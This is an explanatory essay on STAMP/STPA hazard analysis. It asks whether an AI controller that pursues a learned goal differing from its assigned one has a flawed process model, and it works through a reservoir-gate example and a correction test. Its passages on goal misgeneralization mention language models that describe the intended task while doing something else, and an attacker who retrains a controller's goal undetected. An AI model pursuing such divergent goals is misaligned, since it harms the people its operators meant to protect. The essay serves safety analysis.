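# Whether an AI system's divergent goals count as a flawed process model in STAMP

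## Controllers, process models and goals in STAMP

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for systems in which software, people and organisations interact in too many ways for a designer to check part by part. Engineers mostly encounter it through STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method built on STAMP for finding hazards, ideally before the system is built. Both come from safety-critical industries such as aviation. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists several recent attempts to apply STPA to frontier AI, the most capable systems now in development.

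One of the standard causes of an unsafe action in STAMP is a flawed process model, which means roughly that the controller, whether a person or a machine, had a false belief about what it was controlling. An AI system with no false beliefs might still act unsafely because it pursues something other than what its designers wanted. Whether that is the same kind of fault, or a different kind that needs a different repair, depends on what a process model is and what else a controller contains.

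### Accidents as inadequate control

Older safety analysis methods model an accident as a chain of failures. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of a tank in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts under pressure and fragments hit people or equipment. An engineer using this model tries to break the chain with a barrier, a spare part or a thicker wall.

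A system can fail even when none of its components breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when Washington State's car ferries came to a standstill because rental cars would not drive off them. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off, as a parked car does on a ferry. The ferries had to wait for tow trucks, even though every device had worked as its makers intended.

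To cover such cases, Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, shifted attention from failures to constraints. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as a death or a failed mission. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, such as two aircraft flying too close together. A safety constraint rules out a hazard, in this case by requiring aircraft to keep a minimum distance apart. In STAMP, an accident happens because nothing adequately enforced the safety constraints. Broken parts still count as causes, but an analyst must also ask why the controls against the breakage were missing or too weak.

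### Once round the loop

Enforcing a constraint requires a control loop. A controller, which can be a person, organisation or machine, issues control actions to keep the controlled process within its constraints. Feedback is the information the controller receives from that process.

Leveson and Thomas use an airliner's braking computer as their running example. On landing, the computer sends a brake command, which is the control action. The brakes and wheels, which are the controlled process, respond. Sensors report wheel speed and whether there is weight on the wheels. The computer updates its record of what the aircraft is doing, works out the next command, and the loop repeats.

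Control loops form a hierarchy. The pilots arm the braking computer, monitor it and can switch it off, so the computer controls the brakes but is also part of the process that the pilots control. Air traffic control is above the pilots. A higher position in this hierarchy means authority, but Leveson and Thomas warn readers not to confuse authority with obedience, because a controller may send a command that nobody follows.

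A controller's process model and control algorithm both matter a great deal for AI. The process model is the set of internal beliefs the controller uses to make decisions. These beliefs may concern the controlled process or any other relevant aspect of the system or its environment. The control algorithm is the decision-making that determines the control actions, given the process model and other inputs. In a human controller, the process model is usually called a mental model, and the control algorithm is usually called operating procedures or decision-making rules.

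This section uses "belief" in a minimal sense that doesn't imply consciousness. The braking computer's beliefs are entries in its process model, such as "aircraft is skidding" or "aircraft has landed", and a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense.

Leveson lists four conditions a controller must meet to control a system. It must have at least one goal, such as holding some quantity at a set value (the goal condition). It must be able to affect the system's state (the action condition). It must be, or contain, a model of the system (the model condition), and it must be able to find out what state the system is in (the observability condition). A braking computer fails the action condition if it has no line to the brakes, and the observability condition if it has no wheel sensors.

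Leveson adds that in STAMP the goal is the set of safety constraints that each controller must enforce. In *STPA Introduction*, a set of workshop slides, Thomas (2024) traces the four conditions to the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby and makes the first one stricter, stating that a controller "must have and prioritize appropriate goals". A controller that pursues the wrong goal meets the requirement to have a goal, but not the requirement that the goal be appropriate.

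Goals are also part of what control means. For Leveson and Thomas, control involves purposeful decisions, and control actions always serve some goal. A temperature signal may trigger a fan without controlling it, because influence alone is not control.

### Four reasons for unsafe behaviour

An unsafe control action is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a hazard in a particular context. For example, a brake command is appropriate during landing but may be disastrous during takeoff. Control can go wrong in four ways: the controller withholds an action that safety requires, takes one that creates a hazard, gets the timing or order wrong, or continues an action for too long or stops it too soon.

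Leveson and Thomas require an analyst to describe the context of an unsafe control action as the true state of affairs, never as the controller's belief about it. For example, the analyst should write "The computer brakes during a normal takeoff", not "The computer brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing", which mixes the unsafe action with one possible cause of it. An analyst can therefore establish that an AI system acted unsafely before determining what it believed or wanted.

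The analyst looks for causes in the last step of STPA, after identifying the losses and hazards, drawing the control structure and listing the unsafe control actions. For each unsafe control action, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which describe the causal factors that could lead to that action or to the hazard. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller itself might behave unsafely.

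One is physical failure. The braking computer loses power as the aircraft rolls down the runway, and no brake command comes.

An inadequate control algorithm can also lead to unsafe control. The braking computer may take too long over its calculations and brake too late. Human controllers have the same problem when pilots see a fault warning but leave the braking computer on because their procedures don't include switching it off. The algorithm may have been specified wrongly, implemented badly, or made unsuitable by later changes in the world around it.

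Another cause is unsafe control input, where a controller acts on a bad instruction from another controller. Leveson gives the example of two American F-15 fighters that shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in 1994. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft types that required them to switch their radios to a mode older sets could receive. Whoever drew up the list had left off the Black Hawks, so the helicopters could not hear the pilots' broadcasts.

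The remaining reason is an inadequate process model. Leveson and Thomas define a process model as flawed when it "does not match reality". During anti-skid braking, for example, the wheels may lock briefly and the measured wheel speed drop to zero. If the computer's process model then records the aircraft as stopped, the computer will stop braking while the aircraft is still moving fast. The sensor measured the wheel speed correctly, but the computer drew the wrong conclusion about the aircraft. A controller's process model can also be wrong because feedback was incorrect, late or missing, or because nobody designed a channel for it.

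Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to consider a controller's beliefs about past and present states, how the process behaves over time, other controllers, and the future. An AI system that sees its immediate surroundings correctly can therefore still have an inaccurate process model if it is wrong about what will happen next.

### The Mars Polar Lander

A frequent example in the STAMP literature is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost on arrival at Mars in December 1999. It was designed to slow down using the Martian atmosphere, then a parachute, then software-controlled descent engines. The software had to shut off the engines as soon as the craft touched down, or they would damage it. Sensitive sensors in the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown.

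However, unfolding the legs shook the sensors and produced a false signal. Engineers could expect this, but the software requirements did not mention it. Leveson and Thomas suggest it may have been left out because the software was not supposed to be running at that stage of the descent, and its engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. In their account, the software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Thomas puts the impact speed at 80 kilometres an hour.

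He maps the accident onto the control loop. The unsafe control action was the command to disable the thrusters while the spacecraft was in the air. The process model represented the spacecraft as being on the ground because vibration of the legs had produced a touchdown signal in mid-air. No component failed. Leveson states the safety constraint as a requirement that the craft not strike the surface with more than a certain force. Nothing in the case suggests that the software served any other goal, and the same command would have been correct 40 metres lower. The lander is a clear example of a process model flaw because a false belief triggered a sensible rule for cutting the engines.

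The cause of the Mars Polar Lander's loss is less certain than textbook accounts imply. The lander sent back no telemetry during its descent. The official investigation is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). According to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews, the board found compelling evidence for a premature engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it and could not exclude other causes. A NASA announcement, also on SpaceNews, says there is no way to know whether the lander got as far as firing its engines for the final descent, but that if it did, a premature shutdown is "almost certain". The design flaw is therefore better established than its role in the crash, and it is enough to explain what a flawed process model is.

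### When the goal is wrong

AI systems fit easily into STAMP as controllers. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) names agents built on large language models as possible controllers, alongside people, teams and ordinary programs. An AI system can also be the controlled process, with its developers or operators as the controllers.

The goals of AI controllers are harder to fit into STAMP. In a conventional project, engineers divide the safety constraints into responsibilities and assign them to controllers. An aircraft's braking computer, for instance, must engage the brakes on landing or when the pilots abandon a takeoff. A controller's assigned goal is the constraint or responsibility that designers give it, and its actual goal is the outcome that its choices pursue. In hand-written software, a programming error may make the two differ, but someone still wrote the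 objective in the code. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that many objectives in traditional systems are explicitly programmed and stable, whereas an AI controller may pursue objectives in line with "its learned goals". The paper adds that an AI system could operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. It also states that its framework does not attempt to deal with alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people intend.

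A divergent goal is an actual goal that differs from the assigned goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its abilities in new situations but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

Suppose engineers trained a braking controller instead of programming it, and trained it only on long, dry runways, where braking smoothly always stopped the aircraft in time. On a short, wet runway, the controller might brake as skilfully as before but still aim for smoothness, and the aircraft would overrun the runway. This could happen even if the controller's sensors were accurate, its process model correctly located the aircraft and the end of the runway, and it predicted the overrun.

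Whether an AI system with true beliefs and a wrong goal has a flawed process model matters because analysts use that label to decide where to look for causes. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to explain why the feedback or information was inadequate in every scenario where it was. For the lander, that search leads to the vibrating legs and the missing requirement. For the imaginary braking controller, it could find nothing, since the information was fine. The STAMP texts do not explicitly settle the question, and a few passages blur the distinction between a controller's beliefs and its goals.

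The other question is whether goal misgeneralization, which researchers have produced in experiments, can be redescribed as a flawed process model. It does look a little like a factual error, since the braking controller learned in training that it should aim for smoothness and was in some sense wrong about that. If it holds a false belief about its task, its fault is the same kind as the lander's. If it has no belief about its task and only aims for smooth stops, it is much less clear what in its process model fails to match reality.

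## Where the STAMP texts draw the line between beliefs and goals

Whether a wrong goal can count as a flawed process model depends on what Leveson and Thomas allow a process model to contain. Most of their writing supports placing beliefs in the process model and goals elsewhere, but several passages, mostly in Leveson's 2011 book, don't fit this division.

### The case for a clean line

Leveson and Thomas trace process model flaws to feedback that is wrong, misread, late or absent. A controller that is switched off or busy with another task may also ignore correct feedback. Default values can make missing feedback worse. TCAS, a system that helps pilots avoid collisions with other aircraft, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, so a pilot who reboots it in the air may give it false information about the flight. All of these flaws leave the controller misinformed, and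 none covers a controller that has the right information but uses it to pursue the wrong goal.

They list several things a controller can have beliefs about: the state of the process, modes of operation, capabilities, the controller's own earlier actions, sensors and actuators. In an appendix on finding causes, they sort the information an automated controller uses into four types: the state of the controlled process, the state of other controllers, the automation's own operating mode and, in some newer systems, the state of the human operator, such as drowsiness. Goals appear in neither list. The first list ends with a catch-all for other relevant aspects of the system or environment, so the omission isn't conclusive. But everything they name before the catch-all is something a controller can be right or wrong about. The goal of stopping smoothly can be good or bad, but it isn't right or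 wrong about anything.

The same appendix suggests that a wrong goal would be a flaw in the control algorithm rather than in the process model. Leveson and Thomas give the control algorithm two functions, choosing control actions and updating the process model. The safety requirements that STPA produces for an automated controller are requirements on this algorithm, and unsafe control can result when people communicate those requirements badly or fail to verify them. On this account, an engineer who programs the wrong requirement into a controller has made a mistake in the control algorithm, even if every sensor reading is correct.

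The STAMP texts' method for deciding what a process model should contain also keeps beliefs and goals apart. The analyst starts with a controller's responsibilities, then asks what information the controller needs to carry out each one and what feedback would provide it. The results for the airliner's braking computer are as follows.

| Responsibility | What the computer must know | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
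| Brake when the pilots ask for it | The pilots are asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, motion sensors |
| Brake automatically on landing or an abandoned takeoff | The aircraft has landed, or the pilots have abandoned the takeoff | Weight on wheels, throttle lever angle |

The responsibilities stay in the left-hand column. They are the reason the computer needs to know about skids, not part of what it knows.

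In the top row, the process model does include something about what somebody wants, but only as a belief about the pilots. If the computer fails to register that the pedal was pressed, its process model is flawed. If it registers the press and still doesn't brake, an analyst has to look for the fault outside the process model.

### The thermostat's setpoint

Leveson's thermostat example does not fit this division, because it puts a goal inside the process model. The thermostat's very simple process model contains the current temperature, the setpoint (the temperature to aim for) and "perhaps a few control laws about how temperature is changed". Leveson also treats the setpoint as a goal, since maintaining it is her example of the condition that a controller must have a goal.

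Leveson also says that every process model must contain "the required relationship among the system variables", which she identifies with the control laws. A required relationship is a standard for the process to meet, not a description of it. A chapter earlier, she uses "control laws" as another name for the constraints that enforce safety, and in STAMP those constraints are the controller's goal. A strict reading of these passages puts the goal inside the process model. She probably didn't mean anything so definite, because she also uses "control law" for a function that operates on the values of the controlled variables, which sounds much more like a control algorithm.

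Her diagrams don't match the thermostat passage either. In her drawing of a standard control loop, the set points are inside the controller, next to the control algorithms. Her later drawing of what can go wrong in a loop has no set points. Its controller has a control algorithm that may be inadequate and a process model that may be inconsistent, incomplete or incorrect.

Leveson and Thomas used a thermostat again in the Handbook seven years later, in an appendix for readers who aren't engineers. This thermostat's goal is to keep the temperature within a range. The goal is now separate from the process model, which contains the state of the room and perhaps the temperature outside or the usual fluctuations. They don't present this change as a correction, so it's only weak evidence that either of them had changed their mind.

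It is still the better description. Suppose the thermostat has recorded a room temperature of 18 degrees when the room is at 21. The record is wrong and needs to change. Now suppose the setpoint is 21 and the room is at 18. The setpoint isn't wrong, and the heating comes on because the setpoint is above the room temperature.

A setpoint can be false in one sense. If the householder wants 19 degrees and the dial is at 25, the setpoint is a false record of what the householder wants, just as the braking computer might have a false record of the pedal. The setpoint is both a record of an instruction and the thermostat's target. In a thermostat these are always equal, so Leveson could put the setpoint in the process model without causing practical trouble.

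### Beliefs in the tuning

In a footnote on tuning, Leveson and Thomas extend the idea of a belief to numbers that don't look like beliefs at all. Many industrial controllers are of a type called PID (proportional, integral, derivative). A PID controller works from the error $e$, which is the gap between the setpoint and the measured value, and computes its command $u$ by adding three terms:

$$u(t) = K_P\,e(t) + K_I\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_D\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

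The three terms of a PID controller respond to the present error, the error accumulated so far, and how fast the error is changing. An engineer tunes the controller by choosing the three gains, $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$. According to Leveson and Thomas, the gains "represent beliefs about the dynamics of the controlled process", though most people would probably consider them part of the control algorithm. On Leveson and Thomas's view, a badly tuned controller can have a flawed process model.

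As a simplified example, suppose a device that can both heat and cool a room acts once a minute, and each unit of command changes the temperature by $b$ degrees. The controller uses only the first term, so its command is $K_P$ times the error. A minute later, the error is $(1 - bK_P)$ times what it was. An engineer who thinks $b$ is 1 will set $K_P$ to 1, which should remove the error in one step. If $b$ is really 2.5, the error is multiplied by −1.5 each minute. A room that starts 2 degrees too cold becomes 3 degrees too warm, then 4.5 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. The engineer never entered "$b$ is 1" into the controller, but the gain makes sense only on that assumption.

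Leveson treats the loss of a Milstar satellite similarly. The launcher's software calculated steering commands from data that contained a typing error, and she counts that data as essentially part of the software's process model.

These examples matter for trained systems, whose parameters are also numbers rather than sentences. By the footnote's standard, a controller can have a belief that nobody wrote down, so a neural network may have beliefs about its task even if it contains no explicit statement of them. But the footnote concerns beliefs about how the process behaves, which an engineer can measure, so it doesn't imply that every parameter is a belief. An engineer who knew $b$ exactly might still choose a smaller $K_P$ to warm the room gently, and that choice wouldn't be a mistake about the room.

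### Incomplete process models

A process model can also fail because it is incomplete. Leveson considers this the most common way for a process model to be inconsistent with the process. She describes an incomplete model as one that doesn't define "appropriate behavior" for every state or disturbance that could arise. Her wording blurs the line again, because the process model covers what might happen to an aircraft, for example, but what the controller ought to do about it sounds like part of the control algorithm.

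The simple cases don't depend on this wording. If the braking computer has no variable for skidding, it can't pulse the brakes in response to a skid, however good its rules are. Analysts can find such gaps before the aircraft flies by working from responsibilities to variables, as in the table above. Leveson accepts that no model is complete in an absolute sense, but says it should be complete enough for a controller to use it without violating any safety constraints.

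That standard refers to the assigned goal, which makes incompleteness hard to apply to an AI system with a divergent goal. For example, the process model of the imaginary braking controller that learned to aim for smooth stops might have no variable for the length of runway remaining. An analyst who starts from the controller's assigned responsibility will conclude that it needs one. A controller that aims only for smoothness doesn't need one, and training on long runways may never have produced it. The process model is incomplete by Leveson's standard, and the analyst would be right to report that. But the omission is a by-product of the goal, and adding the variable wouldn't prevent the overrun because the controller wouldn't use it.

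### Values without a category

Leveson comes closest to discussing actual goals in a short passage on human decisions. After covering incorrect information and inaccurate process models, she turns to the context in which people work and mentions value systems. She writes that analysts could treat these as inputs to the controller, but that doing so "oversimplifies their role and origin", and that it is too early to classify such influences. The passage supports a clean line between beliefs and goals to the extent that it treats values separately from process models, but it doesn't say where else values belong.

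Elsewhere in the book, values mostly come from higher up in the control structure. When managers delegate decisions and set objectives instead of giving detailed orders, Leveson wants them to state the value criteria explicitly, pass them down through the organisation, and get feedback on the results. If a manager passes down a bad objective, STAMP already classifies this as unsafe control input.

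Leveson also recognises that controllers have goals of their own. In her view, a pharmaceutical company that maximises its profits is pursuing a legitimate goal, but this won't necessarily advance the public goal of safe and effective medicines, even if the company has its facts right. Leveson and Thomas discuss airlines in much the same way. If every airline flew whenever it liked, too many aircraft would try to land at Chicago at five in the afternoon, so air traffic control limits what all of them can do rather than correcting a false belief.

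### One entry for two goals

In STAMP, the safety constraints that serve as a controller's goal are the goal it has been assigned. STAMP has no separate box for the goal the controller actually pursues, so an analyst has to fit that goal into the process model, the control algorithm or the inputs.

For a thermostat, it doesn't matter which box the analyst chooses for the setpoint. A person sets the goal on a dial that anyone can read, and the device is built to pursue that number. If the house is too hot because the dial is at 25, someone should turn it down. Ordinary software is more complicated, but a reviewer can still compare the code with the requirement.

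A trained system has no dial like the thermostat's. Its developers choose the data and the training signal, and training adjusts the system's parameters until it performs well by that signal. No one enters the resulting goal directly or can simply look it up. The thermostat's setpoint both records what its operators want and determines what it pursues, but a trained system might have an accurate record of what its operators want and pursue something else. An analyst who follows the thermostat example would put both the record and the pursuit in the process model. In the usual search for faulty feedback, the analyst would then find that the record is accurate, and might stop without examining what the system pursues.

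The actual goal fits better in the control algorithm, though imperfectly. Two of the causes Leveson and Thomas give for a flawed algorithm are a bad specification and a bad implementation of that specification. Both assume that somebody specified how the controller should make decisions, which developers of a neural network generally don't do. Leveson's earlier diagram has a broader entry, for flaws in the algorithm's creation, which can cover training more easily.

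### Later work

Later STAMP writing leans towards keeping goals out of the process model, although the clearest example is about people rather than machines. In *Engineering for humans*, a 2017 master's thesis that Leveson supervised, France noted that STPA lacked extensive guidance on why people behave as they do, and proposed an extension to provide it. In a paper with the same main title, France and Thomas (2017) applied the extension to how pilots handle a stall, using scenarios from the loss of Air France flight 447.

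*Modelling Driver Decisions to Improve Port Traffic Management During Critical Situations* (Phillips, Rezvani and Rutten, 2021) summarises France's extension as three questions for the analyst: how the operator chose an action, what the operator knew or believed about the system, and how the operator came to believe it. The prompt "Designer vs. operator goals?" comes under the first question, so the analysis covers a human operator's divergent goal as part of the choice of action rather than as one of the operator's beliefs.

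Thomas's slides are consistent with a distinction between beliefs and goals. Thomas (2018) uses one diagram for both human and computer controllers, with a control algorithm and a process model, which he labels "beliefs". In slides on a more formal way of writing loss scenarios, Thomas (2025) reviews the older procedure with a diagram that separates decision making from the process model. His 2024 workshop slides list the need for appropriate goals separately from the need for a model, so a wrong goal would breach a different condition from a false belief. In these slides, Thomas does not state a rule for an automated controller that acquired its goal in training.

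Even with a prompt about goals, analysts can end up writing mostly about beliefs. Phillips and colleagues used France's questions to study a Dutch port where truck drivers kept heading for closed terminals, despite signs directing them to a holding area. They wrote over 400 loss scenarios. Most of those they list for driving to a closed terminal concern information, such as a driver not noticing the diversion or believing that the terminal is about to reopen. They then tried prompts from a different theory of human decision-making, which focused more directly on what drivers were trying to achieve. This time they noted that drivers have deadlines and may need to get home, and that port managers may assume drivers intend to comply with diversions.

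A driver's beliefs do affect what the driver decides to do, which is why Phillips and colleagues also question whether France's three questions can be kept apart. But a belief is still different from a goal. Two drivers can both know that the terminal is shut and the holding area is open, yet one drives to the gate to be first in line when it reopens, while the other wants a rest and follows the signs.

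## An AI with accurate beliefs and a different goal

Saying that two truck drivers share the same beliefs and differ only in their goals is easier than checking it. An invented example with numbers makes the difference easier to see.

Suppose an AI system controls the gate of a reservoir. Before each storm, it must hold the water or release some, without knowing how much will flow in. If it holds and the inflow is heavy, the reservoir floods the houses along its shore, for a loss of 100. If it holds and the inflow is light, there is no loss. Releasing water means a loss of 10 either way, because the town could have used the water. The true chance of heavy inflow is 0.2, and the AI's assigned goal is to minimize the expected loss.

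| | Heavy inflow (chance 0.2) | Light inflow (chance 0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Release | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Releasing is therefore the right choice. More generally, a controller that believes the chance of heavy inflow is $p$ expects a loss of $100p$ from holding, so a controller with the assigned goal will release whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

Agent A has the assigned goal but believes the chance of a flood is only 0.05. It expects a loss of 5 from holding and 10 from releasing, so it holds. Agent B correctly believes the chance is 0.2, but it values only stored water, so it always picks the option that leaves more water in the reservoir. The dam is strong enough to survive a flood, so holding always leaves more. B therefore holds, and would do so even if it were certain a flood was coming.

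Whichever agent is in charge, the gate stays shut and the houses flood in one storm out of five.

### Three explanations for one closed gate

In STPA, the unsafe control action is "The controller does not release water when inflow is heavy". Leveson and Thomas invert each unsafe control action to get a constraint, here "The controller must release water when inflow is heavy". This constraint is the same for A and B, so an engineer can't tell from it what to repair. The right repair depends on the loss scenario, and at least three scenarios fit.

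In one case, the controller doesn't release because it falsely believes the chance of heavy inflow is 0.05, having learned its forecasts from unusually dry decades. The safety requirement is then that operators must compare the forecasts with measured inflows and correct them if they are too low. The cost table shows how accurate the forecasts have to be. Agent A releases when its estimate is above 0.1, so it would make the right choice as long as that estimate was more than half the true figure.

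The controller might also be missing a variable. Suppose its forecast uses rainfall but not snow on the hills, which melts in warm rain. The forecast would then be too low even if every rainfall reading were accurate. The requirement is that the process model include snow depth and that a sensor report it. The sensor alone isn't enough. Leveson and Thomas note that a controller may ignore correct feedback when its process model has nothing for that feedback to update.

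In the third scenario, the controller has a divergent goal. Its forecast is right, but it holds water back because that leaves more in the reservoir. Perhaps its developers trained it in years when the reservoir was never close to full, so storing more was always the better choice. The requirement is that the controller count flood damage at its full cost when it chooses. To verify this, developers could give it forecasts from 0 to 1 and check that it releases water at every value above 0.1. They might also add a spillway that opens automatically at a set water level, which would protect the houses whatever the controller's goal.

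An engineer who picks the wrong scenario could do careful work that doesn't fix the problem. With B in charge, longer rainfall records and a snow sensor would produce an excellent forecast but wouldn't prevent the flood.

### The correction test

Leveson and Thomas start a scenario about a flawed process model by naming a belief that could cause the unsafe action. For agent A, that belief is "heavy inflow is very unlikely". For agent B, there is no such belief to name, because B holds back the water regardless of what it believes about the inflow.

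This suggests a correction test for any controller, in which an analyst asks whether the unsafe action would stop if someone made the controller's beliefs true and complete. If so, a flaw in the process model explains the action; otherwise, the explanation must include something else.

| Believed chance of heavy inflow | Expected cost of holding | Expected cost of releasing | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
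| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Holds | Holds |
| 0.2 (true) | 20 | 10 | Releases | Holds |
| 1 | 100 | 10 | Releases | Holds |

Accurate information about the inflow would lead A to open the gate. B already had an accurate belief about the inflow and kept the gate closed anyway, so correcting its beliefs would not have changed its action. B therefore has no process model flaw, even though it performs the same unsafe action as A.

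"Complete" needs a limit, because nobody could have known before the storm whether the inflow would be heavy. Imagine another agent that cares about the houses but assigns a flood a loss of 40 instead of 100. At the true chance of 0.2, its expected loss is 8 from holding and 10 from releasing, so it holds. If it knew that a flood was coming, it would compare 40 with 10 and release. If "complete" meant perfect foresight, the test would attribute the agent's choice to a bad forecast, when the forecast was fine and the agent undervalued the houses. It would also count every reasonable gamble that went badly as a flawed process model. The correction should therefore supply only what the controller could have known when it acted, which here is the 0.2 chance.

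A controller can also have both faults. An agent with A's belief and B's goal has a flawed process model by any standard, since it puts the chance at 0.05. Correcting the belief removes that flaw, but the agent still holds. The analyst should report both faults and expect no improvement until someone deals with the goal.

In an invented example, the author can state what each agent believes. An analyst watching a real gate may not know what its controller believes, and some different combinations of beliefs and goals lead to the same choices. This makes it harder to find out which fault a controller has, but A and B would still need different repairs.

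### The control algorithm or a separate entry

The correction test rules out the process model as the explanation for B, but it doesn't identify the fault. Correcting beliefs also wouldn't help an agent that has the right forecast and the right goal but calculates so slowly that the storm arrives before it opens the gate. Like the braking computer that calculates too slowly, this agent has an inadequate control algorithm, and B's fault can be classified the same way.

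However, these two faults need different fixes. A faster computer would correct the slow agent, but it would only let B decide sooner to keep the gate shut. An analyst who classifies B's fault under the control algorithm should therefore state that the problem is its goal. A separate entry for goals would make analysts less likely to omit this.

The choice of entry also affects security. Leveson and Thomas ask analysts to consider whether an adversary could have introduced a flaw in the control algorithm, and they warn that in some systems outsiders can change the algorithm without the human controller knowing. An attacker who retrained agent A to value only stored water would leave its sensors and forecasts intact, so a search for falsified readings wouldn't find the attack.

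### Human operators who know the facts

France's extension for human controllers treats an operator's goals as part of the choice of action, and gives analysts guidance on people who know the relevant facts and act unsafely anyway. Workshop slides that France and Thomas wrote with General Motors engineers, a year before her 2017 thesis, show how this works in practice.

In *STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (2016), Green, Vernacchia and colleagues analyse why a driver might not brake for an obstacle when the car is parking itself and the parking computer hasn't reacted to it. They first look for false beliefs. The driver may think the parking system is on when it has switched itself off, expect it to brake automatically, or not realise that the obstacle is in the car's path.

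They then ask why the driver might not brake even when he or she knows that the system is on, that it hasn't reacted and that there is an obstacle in the way. The driver might not know that the brake works during automatic parking, might decide to switch the system off instead, or might still be waiting for it to act. Their last advice at this step is to "consider other driver goals", and they first add goals to their diagram of the driver at this point.

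This procedure is close to the correction test, but Green and colleagues correct only the beliefs they have listed. A driver who still doesn't know that the brake works would presumably use it after learning that it does. Agent B resembles only a driver who wants to find out whether the car will stop by itself, and who could know everything about the brake and still not touch it.

The later version has more prompts about goals, and according to Phillips and colleagues' summary, one is about whether the operator's own goals conflicted. In her thesis, France applied the extension to four parking systems with different levels of automation. France and Thomas present the extension as a way to understand why unsafe behaviour may "appear appropriate in the operational context". This description fits B well, because keeping the gate shut is appropriate for storing water.

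France's extension thus treats a divergent goal much as the correction test does, but an analyst can't apply it to AI systems unchanged. Most people can guess why a driver might ignore a sign, because they know what it is like to be tired or late. They have no similar experience to help them guess what goal a trained gate controller has. The remedies also differ, because developers can retrain a gate controller, whereas car designers can't rewrite a driver's goals and have to change the car or the instructions instead. After retraining, developers still have to check that the new goal is the one they intended.

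### Thomas's scenario method

Thomas has also developed a way of writing loss scenarios that works for any controller, human or not. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, starts with what went into the controller and what came out of it, and leaves its internal workings until later. This gives four classes of scenario. For the reservoir, they look like this:

| Class | Where the problem is | Reservoir scenario |
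|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | The input correctly shows heavy inflow, but the controller doesn't order a release |
| 2 | Feedback | Inflow is heavy, but the input doesn't show it |
| 3 | Control path | The controller orders a release, but the gate doesn't receive the order |
| 4 | Controlled process | The gate receives the order, but doesn't open |

In Thomas's method, Agent B belongs in Class 1. An analyst can put it there knowing only that the input was right and the command was wrong, without deciding whether the fault lies in a belief or in the algorithm.

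A forecast of a 0.2 chance of heavy inflow doesn't show that inflow is heavy, so the scenario as written doesn't quite fit a controller that has to act before the storm. The analyst can fix this by rewriting the unsafe control action as "does not release when the chance of heavy inflow is above 0.1". The input can then correctly show that this condition is met, and B still doesn't release.

Class 1 covers more than divergent goals, however. The boundary between the classes depends on whether the right information reached the controller, and a controller can receive the right information and still form a false belief. If A believes a bad forecast from a weather service, the scenario belongs in Class 2, but if A misreads a good forecast, it belongs in Class 1, as B's does.

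Thomas lists common causes for an analyst to consider when asking why a controller made its decision. They include process models, the rules for interpreting inputs, control algorithms, and "responsibilities (e.g., desired end states)". B's desired end state is a full reservoir, so its goal fits under "responsibilities", separate from both the process model and the control algorithm, although that is an odd name for a goal that nobody assigned.

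Thomas adds that responsibilities can be fixed in the design, supplied as commands while the system runs, or adaptive, in which case the controller develops and changes them as needed. An adaptive responsibility is the closest of the three to a learned goal, but it isn't quite the same, because B's goal may have formed in training and not changed since.

His worked example is the Mars Polar Lander. The scenario with the vibrating legs belongs in Class 2, since the touchdown signal didn't show that the craft was in the air. He also writes a Class 1 scenario, in which the controller disables the thrusters even though its input correctly shows that the craft is in the air. This looks far-fetched for the lander's software, but it is an important possibility to consider for a trained controller, and an analyst using the method has to consider it even when the sensors are good.

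Thomas reports that the approach has been tested for eight years, in fields from nuclear power to software at Google, and that in every case it found scenarios or causes that earlier work had overlooked. This is encouraging, but it is the developer's own summary of his method. It also concerns how many scenarios analysts find, not whether they can recognise a goal that came from training.

### What the operators want

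Someone might object that B must have a false belief about what its operators want, and therefore a flawed process model. The operators want it to prevent floods at a reasonable cost, but it behaves as if they wanted a full reservoir.

STPA can include beliefs of this kind, such as the braking computer's record of what the pilots have asked for. For a human controller, Leveson and Thomas include a mental model of other controllers, which would naturally include an operator's wishes.

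But B could be right about its operators. Suppose its process model contains the whole cost table, the operators' instruction to minimise expected cost, and an accurate prediction that they will be furious about the flood. B still holds the water, because this information doesn't change the fact that it selects actions by how much water they leave. More complicated systems can also combine accurate beliefs with a different goal, and some language models have produced correct descriptions of the intended task while doing something else.

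The objection is right about a different agent. Suppose agent C aims to do whatever its operators want and mistakenly thinks they want to store as much water as possible. C also keeps the gate shut, but it would release water if it were told what they really want. By the correction test, C therefore has a process model flaw, and the fix is better communication between C and its operators.

The objection seems convincing because people tend to imagine every AI system as agent C. If a controller already aims to do what its operators want, any failure to do so must come from a mistake or a lack of ability. The analyst needs to find out whether a particular system has that aim.

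### Desire as belief

A more philosophical objection is that wanting something is the same as believing it to be good. On that view, B would falsely believe that stored water is good and that flooded houses don't matter, so a divergent goal would be a kind of process model flaw.

The opposing view goes back to David Hume, who argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Modern Humeans hold that beliefs and desires are separate states and that action requires both. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Michael Smith (1987) distinguished the two by what happens to each when a person sees that the world doesn't match it. Someone who believes a gate is open tends to lose that belief on seeing it shut, while someone who wants it open tends to keep that desire and may open the gate.

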